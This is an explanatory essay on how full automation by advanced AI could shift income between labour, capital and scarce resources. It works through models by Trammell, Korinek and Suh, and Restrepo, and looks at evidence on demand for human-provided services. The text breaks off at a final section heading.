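# Scarce resources or scarce human labour: who keeps economic value after advanced AI, and what follows for wealth inequality

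## How scarcity decides who gets paid

Income from production goes to the people who supply its inputs. Workers receive wages, and the owners of machines, buildings, land and companies receive profits, interest and rent. In rich countries, workers have long received the larger share. Economists who study advanced AI ask what would happen to this division under full automation, when machines can do every task in production, including building more machines. The question matters for inequality because almost any adult can supply labour, while a much smaller group owns most of the other inputs.

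A factory in which robots build more robots needs software, chips in a data centre, electricity and land, and it may still employ a few people to inspect the product or deal with customers. The revenue from the robots goes to whoever supplied these things. How much each supplier gets has little to do with how necessary the input is. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell in June 2026, gave the rule of thumb: "What is scarce tells you where the value will accrue." The factory could not run without electricity or without air to cool its machines, but it pays nobody for air because air is not scarce.

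A factor of production is an input whose supplier is paid for its part in production. Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, sorted the requisites of production into labour, capital and natural agents such as land. For AI, a more useful distinction is the one Korinek (2024) draws in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, between inputs that investment can multiply and inputs it cannot. Robots, factories, power plants and chips are reproducible capital, while land, minerals and sunlight are fixed resources. Labour counted as fixed throughout the industrial era because companies could not manufacture more workers, and Korinek credits this scarcity for a roughly twentyfold rise in the average return to labour. In the earlier agrarian economy, land was the limit, and population grew until most people earned only enough to survive. Machines that could do any human work would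 in effect make labour reproducible. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so its owner can charge for it mainly because patents and copyright stop other people from copying it.

An input's earnings depend on its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit. Suppose one more technician would let the factory finish two more robots a week. In a competitive market, the technician's weekly pay settles near the value of those two robots, minus the cost of their parts. An employer who offered much less would lose the technician to a rival, and one who offered more would lose money on the hire. Since pay depends on the last unit, a very useful input can be cheap when it is abundant. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, written with Patel, Trammell gives the example of hammers, where a third adds little while people have only two hands.

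### Rent on two fields

The classic account of how scarcity turns into income is Ricardo's explanation of farmland rent in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). In a simple example, two fields take the same labour and equipment to farm. After the labourers are fed, the better field leaves 100 quarters of corn (a quarter is an old measure of grain) and the poorer one 90. While the population is small and good land is plentiful, farmers work only the better land and pay no rent, because they could always move to another free plot. As the population grows, farmers start on the poorer field, where they keep all 90 quarters and pay no rent. The owner of the better field can now charge 10 quarters, because a tenant who pays that still keeps 90, as much as the farmer next door. If demand later brings in a third field that leaves 80, rent on the second field starts at 10 and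 rent on the best field rises to 20, even if its owner has done nothing.

Rent can also arise when no new land is farmed. If a tenant's first £1,000 of capital yields 100 quarters of grain and a second £1,000 on the same land yields only 85 more, the landlord can claim the difference of 15 quarters as rent when the lease ends.

Ricardo concluded that "a rent is paid because corn is high", though many of his contemporaries believed the reverse. If every landlord waived the rent, corn would cost the same and some farmers would live like gentlemen. He also saw that technical progress can hurt the owner of a scarce input. If an improvement lets the first two fields feed everyone, the third goes out of use and rent on the best field drops from 20 quarters to 10. Rent recovers only when the population has grown enough to consume the extra supply.

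Data centre sites work in much the same way. If a data centre costs $10 million a year less to run at one site than at the worst site still in use, the owner of the better site can charge roughly $10 million a year in rent. A real lease would combine this rent with payment for the building and the electrical substation. Ricardo insisted on separating the two because the return on improvements follows different laws from the return on the land itself.

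He reserved the word rent for land. The wider term, scarcity rent, covers any income beyond what it takes to keep an input in use that the owner receives because supply cannot expand to meet demand. Chip makers can earn it too. Korinek's example is an Nvidia GB200 chip, which cost around $60,000 in 2024, partly because there was so little capacity to make such chips. He was certain that the same computing power would be much cheaper within a few years. A rent on chips ends once supply catches up with demand, which does not happen with land, although high land prices do lead builders to use less of it, for instance by building skyscrapers.

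### How easily one input replaces another

An owner's bargaining position also depends on how easily buyers can switch to something else. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. For capital and labour, σ is the percentage by which the ratio of capital to labour rises when wages rise one percent relative to the return on capital. The two inputs are gross substitutes if σ is above 1 and gross complements if it is below 1.

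The standard way to put this into a model is a production function with a constant elasticity:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output, K capital, L labour, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. If each factor earns its marginal product, the split of income follows directly. Write s for capital's share of income, and let capital per worker grow by a factor g. The new share s′ satisfies

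s′/(1 − s′) = [s/(1 − s)] × g^((σ − 1)/σ)

In this example, capital's share starts at one third, so capital receives 0.5 for every 1 that labour receives, and capital per worker then rises tenfold. If σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to 0.05 and capital's share to about 5 percent. If σ = 2, the exponent is 0.5, so the ratio rises to about 1.58 and capital's share to about 61 percent. The same function gives the table's other quantities, each as a multiple of its starting value.

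| Elasticity σ | Capital share | Output | Wage | Return per unit of capital | Total capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 33% | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 61% | 3.0 | 1.7 | 0.54 | 5.4 |

In the top row, the owners of capital have ten times as many machines but a fifth of their former income. Trammell compares this to a desert where a few people own all the oases. Each owner gains by digging another well, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls faster than the quantity rises and they all end up poorer. In the bottom row, the return on each machine still falls, but by less than the number of machines grows, so the owners' total income rises. Albrecht describes the mechanism this way in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to Trammell's essay, and finds it plausible that robots will make it easy to substitute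 capital for labour, even if it was hard historically.

Wages rise in every row because the example adds capital and holds technology fixed. Technology that lets machines do workers' tasks changes the production function and can lower wages.

Most estimates for the past put σ below 1. Trammell cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robustly that capital in the US economy does not easily replace labour. Those studies cover economies in which people still did much of the work, so they are little guide to σ once machines can do all of it. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti apply the same idea to tasks, and estimate that the elasticity among them is well below 1. This makes the slowest-improving tasks "weak links". Even when machines do most tasks and improve quickly, the tasks left to people hold back total output. An input that holds back output in this way is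 a bottleneck, and its suppliers are in a strong position while it remains one. In the robot factory, a single inspection that only a person could do might account for a large part of the cost.

### Price, share and ownership

People arguing about AI and inequality often conflate the price of an input, its share of income and how unequally people own it, even though these can move in different directions.

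A factor's share of income is its price times its quantity, divided by total income. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, as Patel noted in the interview, yet computing's share of the economy has been shrinking because the price fell even faster. He added that the trend may now be changing, since an H100, an Nvidia chip for AI, cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier. Labour's share can fall even when wages rise. In the bottom row of the table, wages rise by about 70 percent while labour's share drops from 67 to 39 percent. More generally, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove in *Resolving the automation paradox* that for any ratio of capital to labour, one labour share maximises wages, and an economy above that level can raise wages through automation while labour's share declines. A falling labour share is therefore weak evidence that workers are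 getting poorer.

The share has fallen in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put it at 53.0 percent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The true size of the longer decline is disputed, and Imas pointed out to Patel that accounting methods changed considerably over the same decades.

Capital's and labour's shares are also hard to read off one company's books. The robot factory could have no staff and still pay for a lot of labour, because its chip maker and power company employ people. In US electronics manufacturing, the cost of capital came to 30.3 percent of the value of production in 2024, according to the official data series *Computer and Electronic Products* (FRED, 2025). That counts only the manufacturers' own capital. Trammell told Patel that capital receives around 50 percent when each dollar is followed through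 all the suppliers, and that this figure has been very stable. *Tracking the economic singularity* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) tracks the figure because 100 percent would mean a supply chain that reproduces itself without human work. In July 2026 the figure for electronics was flat or slightly falling, although capital's share of the whole economy was still rising.

Cheap automated goods do not guarantee higher rents for the owners of scarce ones, either. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a general resource that people either consume directly or turn into the automated good. Total rent on the fixed good equals

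(β/γ) × (M − qX)

where β and γ are the weights that people put on the fixed good and on the general resource, M is the total amount of that resource, and qX is price times quantity for the automated good. Set β equal to γ and M to 100, and let people spend 40 on automated goods, so that rent is 60. Now automation halves the price. If people buy the same quantity as before, they spend 20 and rent rises to 80. If they buy three times as much, they spend 60 and rent falls to 40. The formula depends on particular assumptions about tastes, and the model leaves labour in the background, but it does identify the quantity to watch, which is total spending on automated goods.

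Who owns a factor is a separate question from how large its share of income is. Trammell observes that two private firms grow 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, which hardly affects income inequality because carrots are such a small part of income. A large factor share widens inequality only if few people own the factor. The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality, runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If half a population has nothing and the other half shares everything equally, it is 0.5.

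If ten households earn equal wages and one of them owns all the capital, a capital share of one third gives a Gini coefficient for income of 0.30. The coefficient rises to 0.55 if the capital share is 61 percent, as in the last row of the table, and falls to 0.04 if the share is 5 percent. If all ten households owned equal amounts of capital, the coefficient would be zero in each case. Real economies are closer to the unequal case, since wealth has been more concentrated than income in every time and place on record.

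Inequality also depends on whether the same people own the different scarce things. Song simulated 200 agents, divided land equally among them, and measured inequality in access to the scarce good. Where the biggest landowners also had the most other purchasing power, the division lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.23 to 0.12. Where they had the least, it raised the coefficient from 0 to 0.12, because the two inequalities had previously cancelled out.

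### Who keeps the factory's revenue

Trammell argues that income in the robot factory goes to the owners of accumulated capital. Once labour is no longer a bottleneck, he argues, robots stay useful as they multiply, and their owners' share of income rises towards 100 percent. Korinek puts more weight on fixed resources, because land, energy and raw materials may become more expensive relative to machines, which companies can always build more of. In the near term, owners of temporary bottlenecks such as chips collect scarcity rents until supply catches up. Those rents would last longer if computing capacity never stopped limiting what people can buy, as in one version of Song's model. Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that as automated goods get cheap, people will spend more of their income on relational services, which customers value partly because a human provides them. He concludes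 that labour's share of income may shrink but will not fall to zero.

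## What happens to wages when machines can do every task

The best-known argument that owners of capital will pull ahead of everyone else comes from the economist Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), which was not about AI. Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate over the generations, until wars or wasteful heirs break it up, because rich people save more and earn better returns. He also argued that as capital accumulates, its owners receive a growing share of all income. Most economists rejected this second claim. Trammell and Patel think these critics have been right so far, but that Piketty will be right once work is fully automated.

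Raval (2019), in *What’s Wrong with Capital in the Twenty-First Century’s Model?*, sets out Piketty's reasoning in two steps. First, a country that saves a fraction s of its net income and grows at a rate g ends up with capital worth s/g years of income. If it saves 12 percent and grows at 3 percent, its capital is worth 4 years of income, and if growth slows to 1 percent, that rises to 12 years. Second, the extra capital lowers the return, so capital's share of income rises only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ, is above 1. With σ at 1.5, tripling the ratio of capital to income would raise capital's share from 30 to 43 percent.

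### Why accumulation has not hurt workers so far

Piketty put σ between 1.3 and 1.6. In rich countries, capital's share of income and the ratio of capital to income both fell between 1910 and 1950 and rose again after 1980, and he took the changes in the ratio to be the cause of the changes in the share. But he measured capital at its market price, which can change even when the physical capital doesn't. If investors fear that a government will nationalise a factory, its price drops even though the same machines still produce the same goods. When Raval leaves out capital gains, the fall and recovery in the ratio disappear in all four countries with long records (France, Germany, Britain and the United States).

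Technical change also makes σ hard to estimate, because any value of σ can fit the same data if we assume the right path of technical change. For US manufacturing between 1970 and 2010, Raval gets 1.9 if he assumes that technology improved capital and labour equally, and 0.56 if he lets it favour one of them at a steady rate. The lower estimate has a confidence interval from 0.05 to 1.07, so this series alone does not quite rule out a value above 1.

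Larger collections of estimates are harder to reconcile with Piketty's figure. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020), the review that Trammell and Patel cite, draws on 2,419 estimates and puts the long-run value at 0.45 to 0.87. *Death to the Cobb-Douglas Production Function* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2019) collected 3,186 estimates that averaged 0.9, but the average fell to 0.3 after correction for publication bias and for the choice of data and method. The main recent exception is Karabarbounis and Neiman's cross-country estimate of 1.25. Even that is below the roughly 1.33 that *The Piketty Transition* gives as the minimum for runaway inequality when capital receives 36 percent of income.

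Trammell and Patel add three other kinds of evidence that labour is still the bottleneck in production. Among countries with similar technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares of income. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labour. If a company had a hundred workers and a thousand robots that did the same job, making the robots 1 percent more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent more efficient, so a focus on saving labour makes sense only if labour is the bottleneck. Finally, growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries. If capital could already expand output without more workers, each improvement in technology would have permanently raised the growth rate.

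Piketty answered his critics in a passage that Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* reprinted in 2017. He accepted that standard estimates of the elasticity are lower than his, but objected that they mostly do not capture the long run. Knoblach and colleagues' range does cover the long run. Piketty preferred another explanation, in which property prices, law and bargaining power moved capital's value and its share of income together. He was more cautious about machines than Trammell and Patel, writing only that robots might gradually raise the elasticity.

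### Machines that do the work of people

All these estimates are about capital that people work with, such as the tools that make a carpenter more valuable. A robot carpenter would instead compete with the human one. Brookings' *The great income divide* therefore separates ordinary capital from machines that do a worker's job. Adding such machines lowers wages just as adding workers does, even if σ between ordinary capital and the combined workforce of people and machines is below 1. Korinek models the economy after AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any cognitive work people can do) in the same way, as Y = A·F(K, L + M), where M stands for AI and robots. So even if σ was below 1 throughout the industrial era, as most of the estimates imply, wages could still fall after AGI.

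Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how an economy moves from using machines as tools to using them as workers. They divide all work into small tasks, ranked by how much computation a machine needs to perform them. People can do all the tasks, and machines can do those below a certain level of complexity, which rises over time. The tasks are gross complements, so the economy needs some of each. In automated tasks, one unit of capital does as much as one unit of labour.

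Let Φ be the fraction of tasks that machines can do. While labour is scarce, companies spread their capital over the automated tasks, which gives K/Φ units to each, and keep their workers on the rest, with L/(1 − Φ) units on each. There is less labour per task than capital per task, so labour earns more. As Φ rises, capital has to stretch over more tasks while the workers crowd into fewer. Labour's advantage is gone when

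Φ = K/(K + L)

Beyond that point there are more workers than the remaining human tasks can use, and some of them go back to tasks that machines also do. Output is then

Y = A(K + L)

where A is the level of productivity, and a unit of labour earns A, the same as a unit of capital.

The threshold at which labour loses its premium does not depend on σ, which measures how easily one task substitutes for another. If an economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labour, it reaches the threshold when machines can do 10/11 of all tasks, or about 91 percent. Wages can therefore collapse while the other 9 percent of tasks still need a person. This qualifies Jones and Tonetti's point about weak links, because a task that only people can do limits output but raises pay only while there are too few people to do it.

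The size of the fall follows from the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, which are A = 0.5, σ = 0.5 and 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour. If that amount of capital stays fixed, more automation has these effects:

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Return per unit of capital | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 2.14 | 1.40 | 0.16 | 66% |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 0.30 | 46% |
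| 80% | 2.79 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 22% |
| 82% or more | 2.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 18% |

Output rises by 31 percent and the wage falls by 64 percent.

At lower levels of automation, wages rise because cheap capital takes over some tasks and makes the others more valuable. With these values, the wage peaks when machines can do about 58 percent of tasks, so the simulated economy starts just past the peak. Real economies may not have reached it. Autor and Kausik estimate that labour's share is still above the level that maximises wages in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, and that the falling share accounted for 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. Their result applies only when automation is incomplete. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) simulates a similar pattern, in which wages first rise with the productivity of capital, then lose the whole gain as fewer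 tasks are left for labour.

Past wage growth is a poor guide to when wages will fall. In another case that Korinek and Suh work through, with ten units of capital per unit of labour and σ at 0.2, wages climb steeply until machines can do a little over 80 percent of tasks. By the time machines can do 91 percent of tasks, wages have dropped by about 85 percent.

### The race between automation and saving

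In practice, capital would grow, because people invest more when automation raises the return on capital. The extra capital makes labour scarce again, as long as some tasks still need people. Whether wages rise therefore depends on whether capital accumulates faster than tasks are automated.

In Korinek and Suh's model, households keep investing while the return exceeds their impatience ρ plus the depreciation rate δ. Once labour has lost its scarcity, the return is A, and the economy grows in the long run at

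G = (A − ρ − δ)/η

where η measures how much households dislike uneven consumption over time. The simulations set ρ at 0.04, δ at 0.10 and η at 2, so G is (0.50 − 0.14)/2, or 18 percent a year. This much-quoted growth rate is therefore mostly a consequence of setting A at 0.5. If A were 0.3, growth would be 8 percent.

Their Proposition 7 covers the case where task complexity has no upper limit and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. With the same values, it gives these outcomes:

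| Remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Long-run wage growth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 9% | rate of automation ÷ (1 − σ) | At 1% a year, wages grow 2% a year |
| 9% to 18% | (G − rate of automation) ÷ σ | At 12% a year, wages grow 12% a year |
| Above 18% | None, after a fall to A | Wages stay at 0.5 |

In the top row, investment easily keeps up with automation, and faster automation is good for workers. In the middle row, capital is the limiting factor, and faster automation slows wage growth. Wages still grow, but more slowly than output, so labour's share of income tends to zero. (In the published proposition the share tends to one, which does not fit the growth rates given there.) In the bottom row, the tasks left to humans run out faster than capital can grow.

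If task complexity does have an upper limit, machines eventually reach it, and the wage falls to A no matter how much people save. Extra capital can no longer make labour scarce because no task is left that only people can do.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, each starting with machines doing 61 percent of tasks and labour receiving 66 percent of income. In the business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages both grow at around 2 percent. The two AGI scenarios are based on the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. If automation takes 20 years, wages grow slightly, then collapse before it is complete, and the economy goes on to grow at 18 percent a year. If it takes 5 years, wages collapse after about 3. The last scenario combines rapid automation of many tasks with a long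 tail of tasks that machines cannot do or that law and custom reserve for people. Wages collapse there too, but they recover around year 9, when the capital stock has grown enough to make labour scarce again.

After a permanent collapse, the wage stays at 0.5 while output doubles about every four years, so labour's share shrinks towards zero. The wage stagnates only if A is constant, which is a strong assumption in an economy where machines can do research. When Korinek and Suh let automation speed up technical progress, A rises and wages rise with it. In their version with differently skilled workers, an ever smaller group whose tasks are hardest to automate earns ever higher wages, while most of the workforce loses out.

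### What an hour of work is worth when compute can replace it

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also expects labour's share to go to zero, but he is more optimistic about pay. The input that accumulates in his model is compute, which he defines to include energy where the work is physical. Each kind of work has a compute requirement, the amount a machine needs to do what a person does in an hour. AGI means that this requirement is finite for every kind of work, but it may still be so high that leaving the work to people is cheaper.

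He divides work by whether growth depends on it. Bottleneck work must expand without limit for output to do so, and if it doesn't, its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, logistics, defence and science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed quantity while the economy grows, without becoming ever more valuable. He suggests hospitality, literature and design as examples, and adds that academic economics may be another.

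Restrepo proves that all bottleneck work is eventually automated. While only people can do some piece of it, its price climbs as the rest of the economy grows, until it becomes worth spending compute on. Some supplementary work may never reach that price. If all work is bottleneck work, output ends up as

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the total amount of compute, H is the amount of compute it would take to replace all human workers, and A is now the output from one unit of compute. This has the same form as Korinek and Suh's equation, with people counted in units of compute.

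When machines can do every task, a worker's wage equals the value of the compute needed to replace them. If replacing an hour of work by the robot factory's inspector takes 10 units of compute, and each unit could earn $3 elsewhere, the wage settles at $30 an hour. An inspector who asked for more would lose the job to a machine, and one who earned less would soon get a better offer, since each hour of inspection saves another employer $30 of compute. The wage stays at $30 even if the economy's stock of compute grows a thousandfold, because in the long run an extra unit of compute still produces the same amount.

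Jobs that machines never take over pay less than the cost of the compute needed to replace the worker. A restaurant, for example, would automate its host's job if a human host cost more than the compute for an equally good replacement. The job stays human because so many people are available to do it that the wage is low. Restrepo treats a preference for human company as only raising the compute cost of replacing a worker, so a good enough machine can overcome it. Believers in relational services dispute that a machine can overcome this preference.

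To show how small labour's share could become, Restrepo compares brains with computers. By the estimates he cites, a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and all the world's computers together perform about 10^21, equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 people. Computing capacity would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8-million-fold to match eight billion people, and even then people could account for up to half of the total. That would take roughly 45 to 60 years at the pace of 1980 to 2007, when capacity grew a thousandfold, but growth has been faster since. It would also happen sooner if better software let machines do the same work with less computation than a brain needs. Restrepo allows for 10^54 operations per second in the very long run, which would make labour's share too small to measure.

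Restrepo's optimism about pay comes from a proof that total wages cannot end up below their level before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce as they used to, and earn their old wages. This seems to contradict Korinek and Suh, whose workers lose almost two thirds of their pay, but the two models have different starting points. Restrepo's economy before AGI has no compute, so people work unaided. Unaided workers in Korinek and Suh's model earn A, or 0.5, the same wage they have after the collapse. They lose the extra 0.9 they earned while companies had plenty of capital that still needed workers. An AI-free zone would not bring that back, because its members would have to rent buildings and equipment at the price that owners of automated factories would pay. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if production needs other scarce resources, so it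 offers little reassurance to workers today, who depend on a great deal of equipment.

How wages change on the way to full automation depends on what limits it. If AI systems can already do a job but compute is too scarce to use them everywhere, pay in that occupation adjusts gradually and total wages keep rising. If compute is plentiful and companies are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough can cause a sudden drop in wages, and workers whose last remaining task is automated always take a pay cut. Patel pointed to higher rents for H100 chips in 2026, which suggests that compute is scarce for now.

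Restrepo also has a version in which AI does scientific research. Compute then raises productivity as well as output, and because productivity multiplies people's contribution too, his equations imply that wages grow indefinitely. Output grows faster, so labour's share still goes to zero. In both models, therefore, wages can rise after full automation if technology keeps improving, but they grow more slowly than the economy.

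### Why comparative advantage does not prevent this

A common reply to such models, made by the writer Noah Smith in 2024, is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because each can concentrate on what it gives up least to make. People could trade with machines in the same way. Korinek answers that comparative advantage explains why trade is worthwhile but not how the terms of trade change. Horses still have a comparative advantage over humans in some tasks, but the combustion engine destroyed most of their economic value.

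Restrepo explains where the argument breaks down. Suppose people in the robot factory do all the inspections, 1,000 a day, and machines do everything else. If the number of machines doubles, the factory needs 2,000 inspections, and the price of an inspection rises because no more people are available. Eventually it becomes profitable to have machines do the other 1,000. From then on, an inspection is worth what it costs a machine to do one, even if a person does it. Similarly, in textbook trade theory, when a very large country trades with a small one, the large country produces both goods and its costs determine the price at which they trade.

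So comparative advantage still gives people work to do, and their wages stay above zero in both models, but those wages may not cover food and rent.

### Whether capital can keep growing

Albrecht accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share can approach 100 percent. For that to happen, he argues, either capital and labour must be perfect substitutes or capital must accumulate without end. Endless accumulation requires the return on the next machine to exceed depreciation plus savers' impatience at every level of the capital stock. If the return falls below that sum at any level, accumulation stops there.

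An elasticity above 1 does not ensure this. Suppose the elasticity is 2 and capital starts with a third of income. As people build more machines, the return on each falls, but never below a third of its starting value. If the return starts at 20 percent, the floor is just under 7 percent. Savers who need 13 percent will stop adding capital when there is about 4.4 times as much per worker as at the start, and capital's share of income will settle at 51 percent. Albrecht calls this kind of outcome a transition scenario, with capital's share at 50 to 70 percent, and objects that Trammell and Patel skip from easy substitution to a world where labour's share is zero.

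Rapid progress also raises the return that capital must earn, because it makes equipment obsolete. Trammell cites an estimate that graphics chips lose 30 percent of their value a year. If investors' impatience adds 3 percentage points, capital has to earn 33 percent a year forever.

Workers in Korinek and Suh's economy become perfect substitutes for capital once automation passes the threshold, yet they still earn a wage of A. This counts against Albrecht's claim that perfect substitution would make labour worthless regardless of how much capital exists. With 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour, workers receive 18 percent of income, and their share falls further only if capital keeps growing. In both cases, then, the outcome depends on how much capital accumulates.

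Korinek and Suh assume that Albrecht's condition holds. After full automation, output in their model rises linearly with capital, so the return is A however much capital there is, and they assume that A exceeds the hurdle, ρ + δ. They set A at 50 percent and the hurdle at 14 percent, which gives growth of 18 percent a year. With Albrecht's hurdle of 33 percent, growth would be 8.5 percent, and with a hurdle above 50 percent it would stop. The assumption has some justification, because capital in their model earns less than A while labour is scarce. If people already find investment worthwhile then, they should find it more worthwhile after full automation, unless the hurdle rises. Restrepo does not help on this point, because he assumes that compute grows without limit.

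Obsolescence is a weaker obstacle than the required return of 33 percent implies. An old chip loses value because a new one does the same work for less money, so next year's savings will also buy more computing. If chip prices fall by 30 percent a year and the work a chip does keeps its value, the return on each dollar invested rises every year, while the allowance for obsolescence stays at 30 percentage points. The return eventually exceeds 33 percent. But it won't rise if the value of the work falls as fast as chip prices.

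The assumption that output rises in proportion to capital is harder to defend when production needs a fixed resource such as land. The return on capital then falls as machines multiply, and accumulation ends where Albrecht says it will. This does not help wages, because Korinek and Suh find that labour then stops being scarce sooner. Demand could also reduce capital's share. Trammell told Patel that if people quickly get all they want of fully automated goods, the value of another unit could fall faster than the quantity rises. People would then spend most of their money on whatever they still wanted a human to do. He does not expect this, because new kinds of automated goods have kept appearing, but he said it could go either way.

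## Work that customers want a human to do

In Restrepo's model, workers can earn no more than the cost of the compute it would take to replace them. That limit matters less where customers don't want the replacement. Trammell notes in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that people spend more in total to watch humans play chess than to watch bots, even though the bots play far better. Imas thinks the same preference could keep people employed across a large part of the economy.

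Imas counts teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality, art and performance among relational services. A relational service can also be just one part of a job. He told Patel that if patients will pay more for a doctor to deliver the diagnosis and offer support, that part of the work is relational even if machines do the rest. His business example is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making to raise its margins, decided this was a mistake, and began to hire more baristas per store.

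Suppose a family spends $80 of every $100 on goods that machines can make and $20 on human services. If the goods become ten times cheaper, the family can buy everything it bought before for $28 and has $72 left over. Imas expects much of the extra money to go to human services rather than more goods, because richer people especially want those services. Human services also become more expensive relative to goods, since an hour of a nurse's time still takes an hour to provide. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it further raises the share of spending that goes to services if people don't cut back much on them.

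Something similar happened to farming. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 percent do now, although farms produce far more food. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and spending and workers moved to manufacturing and then to services. Imas accepts that land, energy and compute may also take a lot of income after AI, but he expects labour's share to stay substantial even if it shrinks.

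### How spending changes as people get richer

Imas relies on *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, in which Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020) asked why jobs moved from farms to factories to services. Changing prices and rising incomes could each explain the shift. They used data on 39 countries since the Second World War and household surveys from the United States and India. They estimate that when an average American household's total spending rises by 10 percent and prices stay the same, the household buys 3.7 percent more farm products, 8.3 percent more manufactured goods and 12 percent more services. The pattern was much the same for households above and below the median income, so the desire for services does not seem to fade as people get richer.

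Imas cites a finding by Comin and colleagues that income effects account for over 75 percent of structural change, meaning the movement of jobs and spending between sectors. That figure comes from a 2019 draft, and the 2020 version gives 73 percent. Both are shares of the changes that their model predicts. The model accounts for only 29 percent of the variation in employment shares within countries, though that is about twice as much as two rival models do. The economist Timo Boppart used one of those rival models to study the United States and found that prices and incomes mattered about equally.

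A bigger problem for Imas is that services in such data include banking and telecommunications, which AI may automate, as well as nursing. The estimates therefore don't show whether richer people want more human contact or just more services. Services also can't keep growing much faster than total spending once they make up most of it. Comin and colleagues estimate from cross-country data that 10 percent more spending raised demand for services by 12.9 percent in Tanzania in 2000, but by only 10.4 percent in the Netherlands. In rich countries, then, relational services would have to grow largely at the expense of other services, and a study with three broad sectors provides little evidence about that shift.

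Household budgets give somewhat more direct evidence. In the US Consumer Expenditure Survey for 2022, the top fifth of households by income spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth. Imas points out that the gap was much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education. These categories are only a rough guide to spending on human labour, since entertainment also includes televisions. The economist Joachim Hubmer traced how much labour goes into 362 kinds of goods and services, including their supply chains, and found that richer households spend a larger fraction of their money on labour-intensive products.

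In his Forethought essay, Trammell accepts this result but draws attention to the rest of it: labour's share of US income fell over the period Hubmer studied. Americans were getting richer and capital goods were getting cheaper relative to consumer goods, and both changes should have raised labour's share. But new technology kept creating new uses for capital, which outweighed them. So the income effect that Imas describes is real, but in recent decades it has not been strong enough to keep labour's share from falling.

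### What people will pay for a human maker

Imas also needs to explain why demand for human services would keep growing once people are very rich. He suggests that people want things partly because others can't have them, and that this desire is hard to satisfy because it is comparative. In *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2024) found that people will pay more for a good as experimenters explicitly bar more people from getting it. In one experiment, willingness to pay roughly doubled when participants learned that a randomly chosen group would be excluded. The participants were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off, and the random exclusion gave them no information about the good's quality.

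This experiment was about exclusion, not who made the product. The owner of a private beach or the maker of limited-edition, robot-built watches could profit from the same desire. To connect exclusivity to human work, Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid for art prints. According to Imas, being the only copy instead of one of many added 44 percent to the value of a human-made print and 21 percent to the value of an AI-made one. He attributes the difference to people seeing AI work as reproducible however few copies exist. But he told Patel that the number of copies made no difference to the value of the AI print, so the size of the effect for AI is uncertain.

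Even the 44 percent premium applies to a single object, so an artist who sells 500 copies to earn more money loses it. The experiment was also run when people had ordinary incomes and most goods still needed human labour, so it can't show what fraction of their income people would spend on human work if machines made everything else cheaply.

Other experiments find that the preference for human work is weaker in practice than people say. In *Would you read a story written by a machine?*, Abel and Johnson (2025) tested whether people who say they prefer human authors act on that preference. They had ChatGPT write a short story in the style of the novelist Jason Brown and recruited a representative sample of over 650 people. They reported in Stuff (2025) that people said they preferred human work, but most spent as much time and money on the story when it was labelled as AI-written. Researchers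 at Columbia Business School found that people valued human-made art more highly when they could compare it with AI art, but not when nobody had mentioned AI. In experiments that MIT Sloan describes, people who knew the source of the content favoured human work but showed no aversion to AI work.

What customers value in stories and prints is also a poor guide to what they value in nursing. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of work: work valued for a person's presence, such as therapy; objects valued because someone made them by hand; and work that the law reserves for a licensed person who can be held responsible. It argues that treating these as one kind risks overestimating how widely customers will pay extra for a human. Legal protection could keep some people employed even if customers didn't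 care whether a human did the work, although Trammell told Patel that he expects such rules to be transitional.

Imas agrees that the evidence is thin. He said in the same interview that "we don't have any data" about how demand responds to prices. He would like researchers to ask customers what they would pay for a service that machines provide entirely, and what they would pay if a person still did one particular task.

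### If automated output rises a hundredfold

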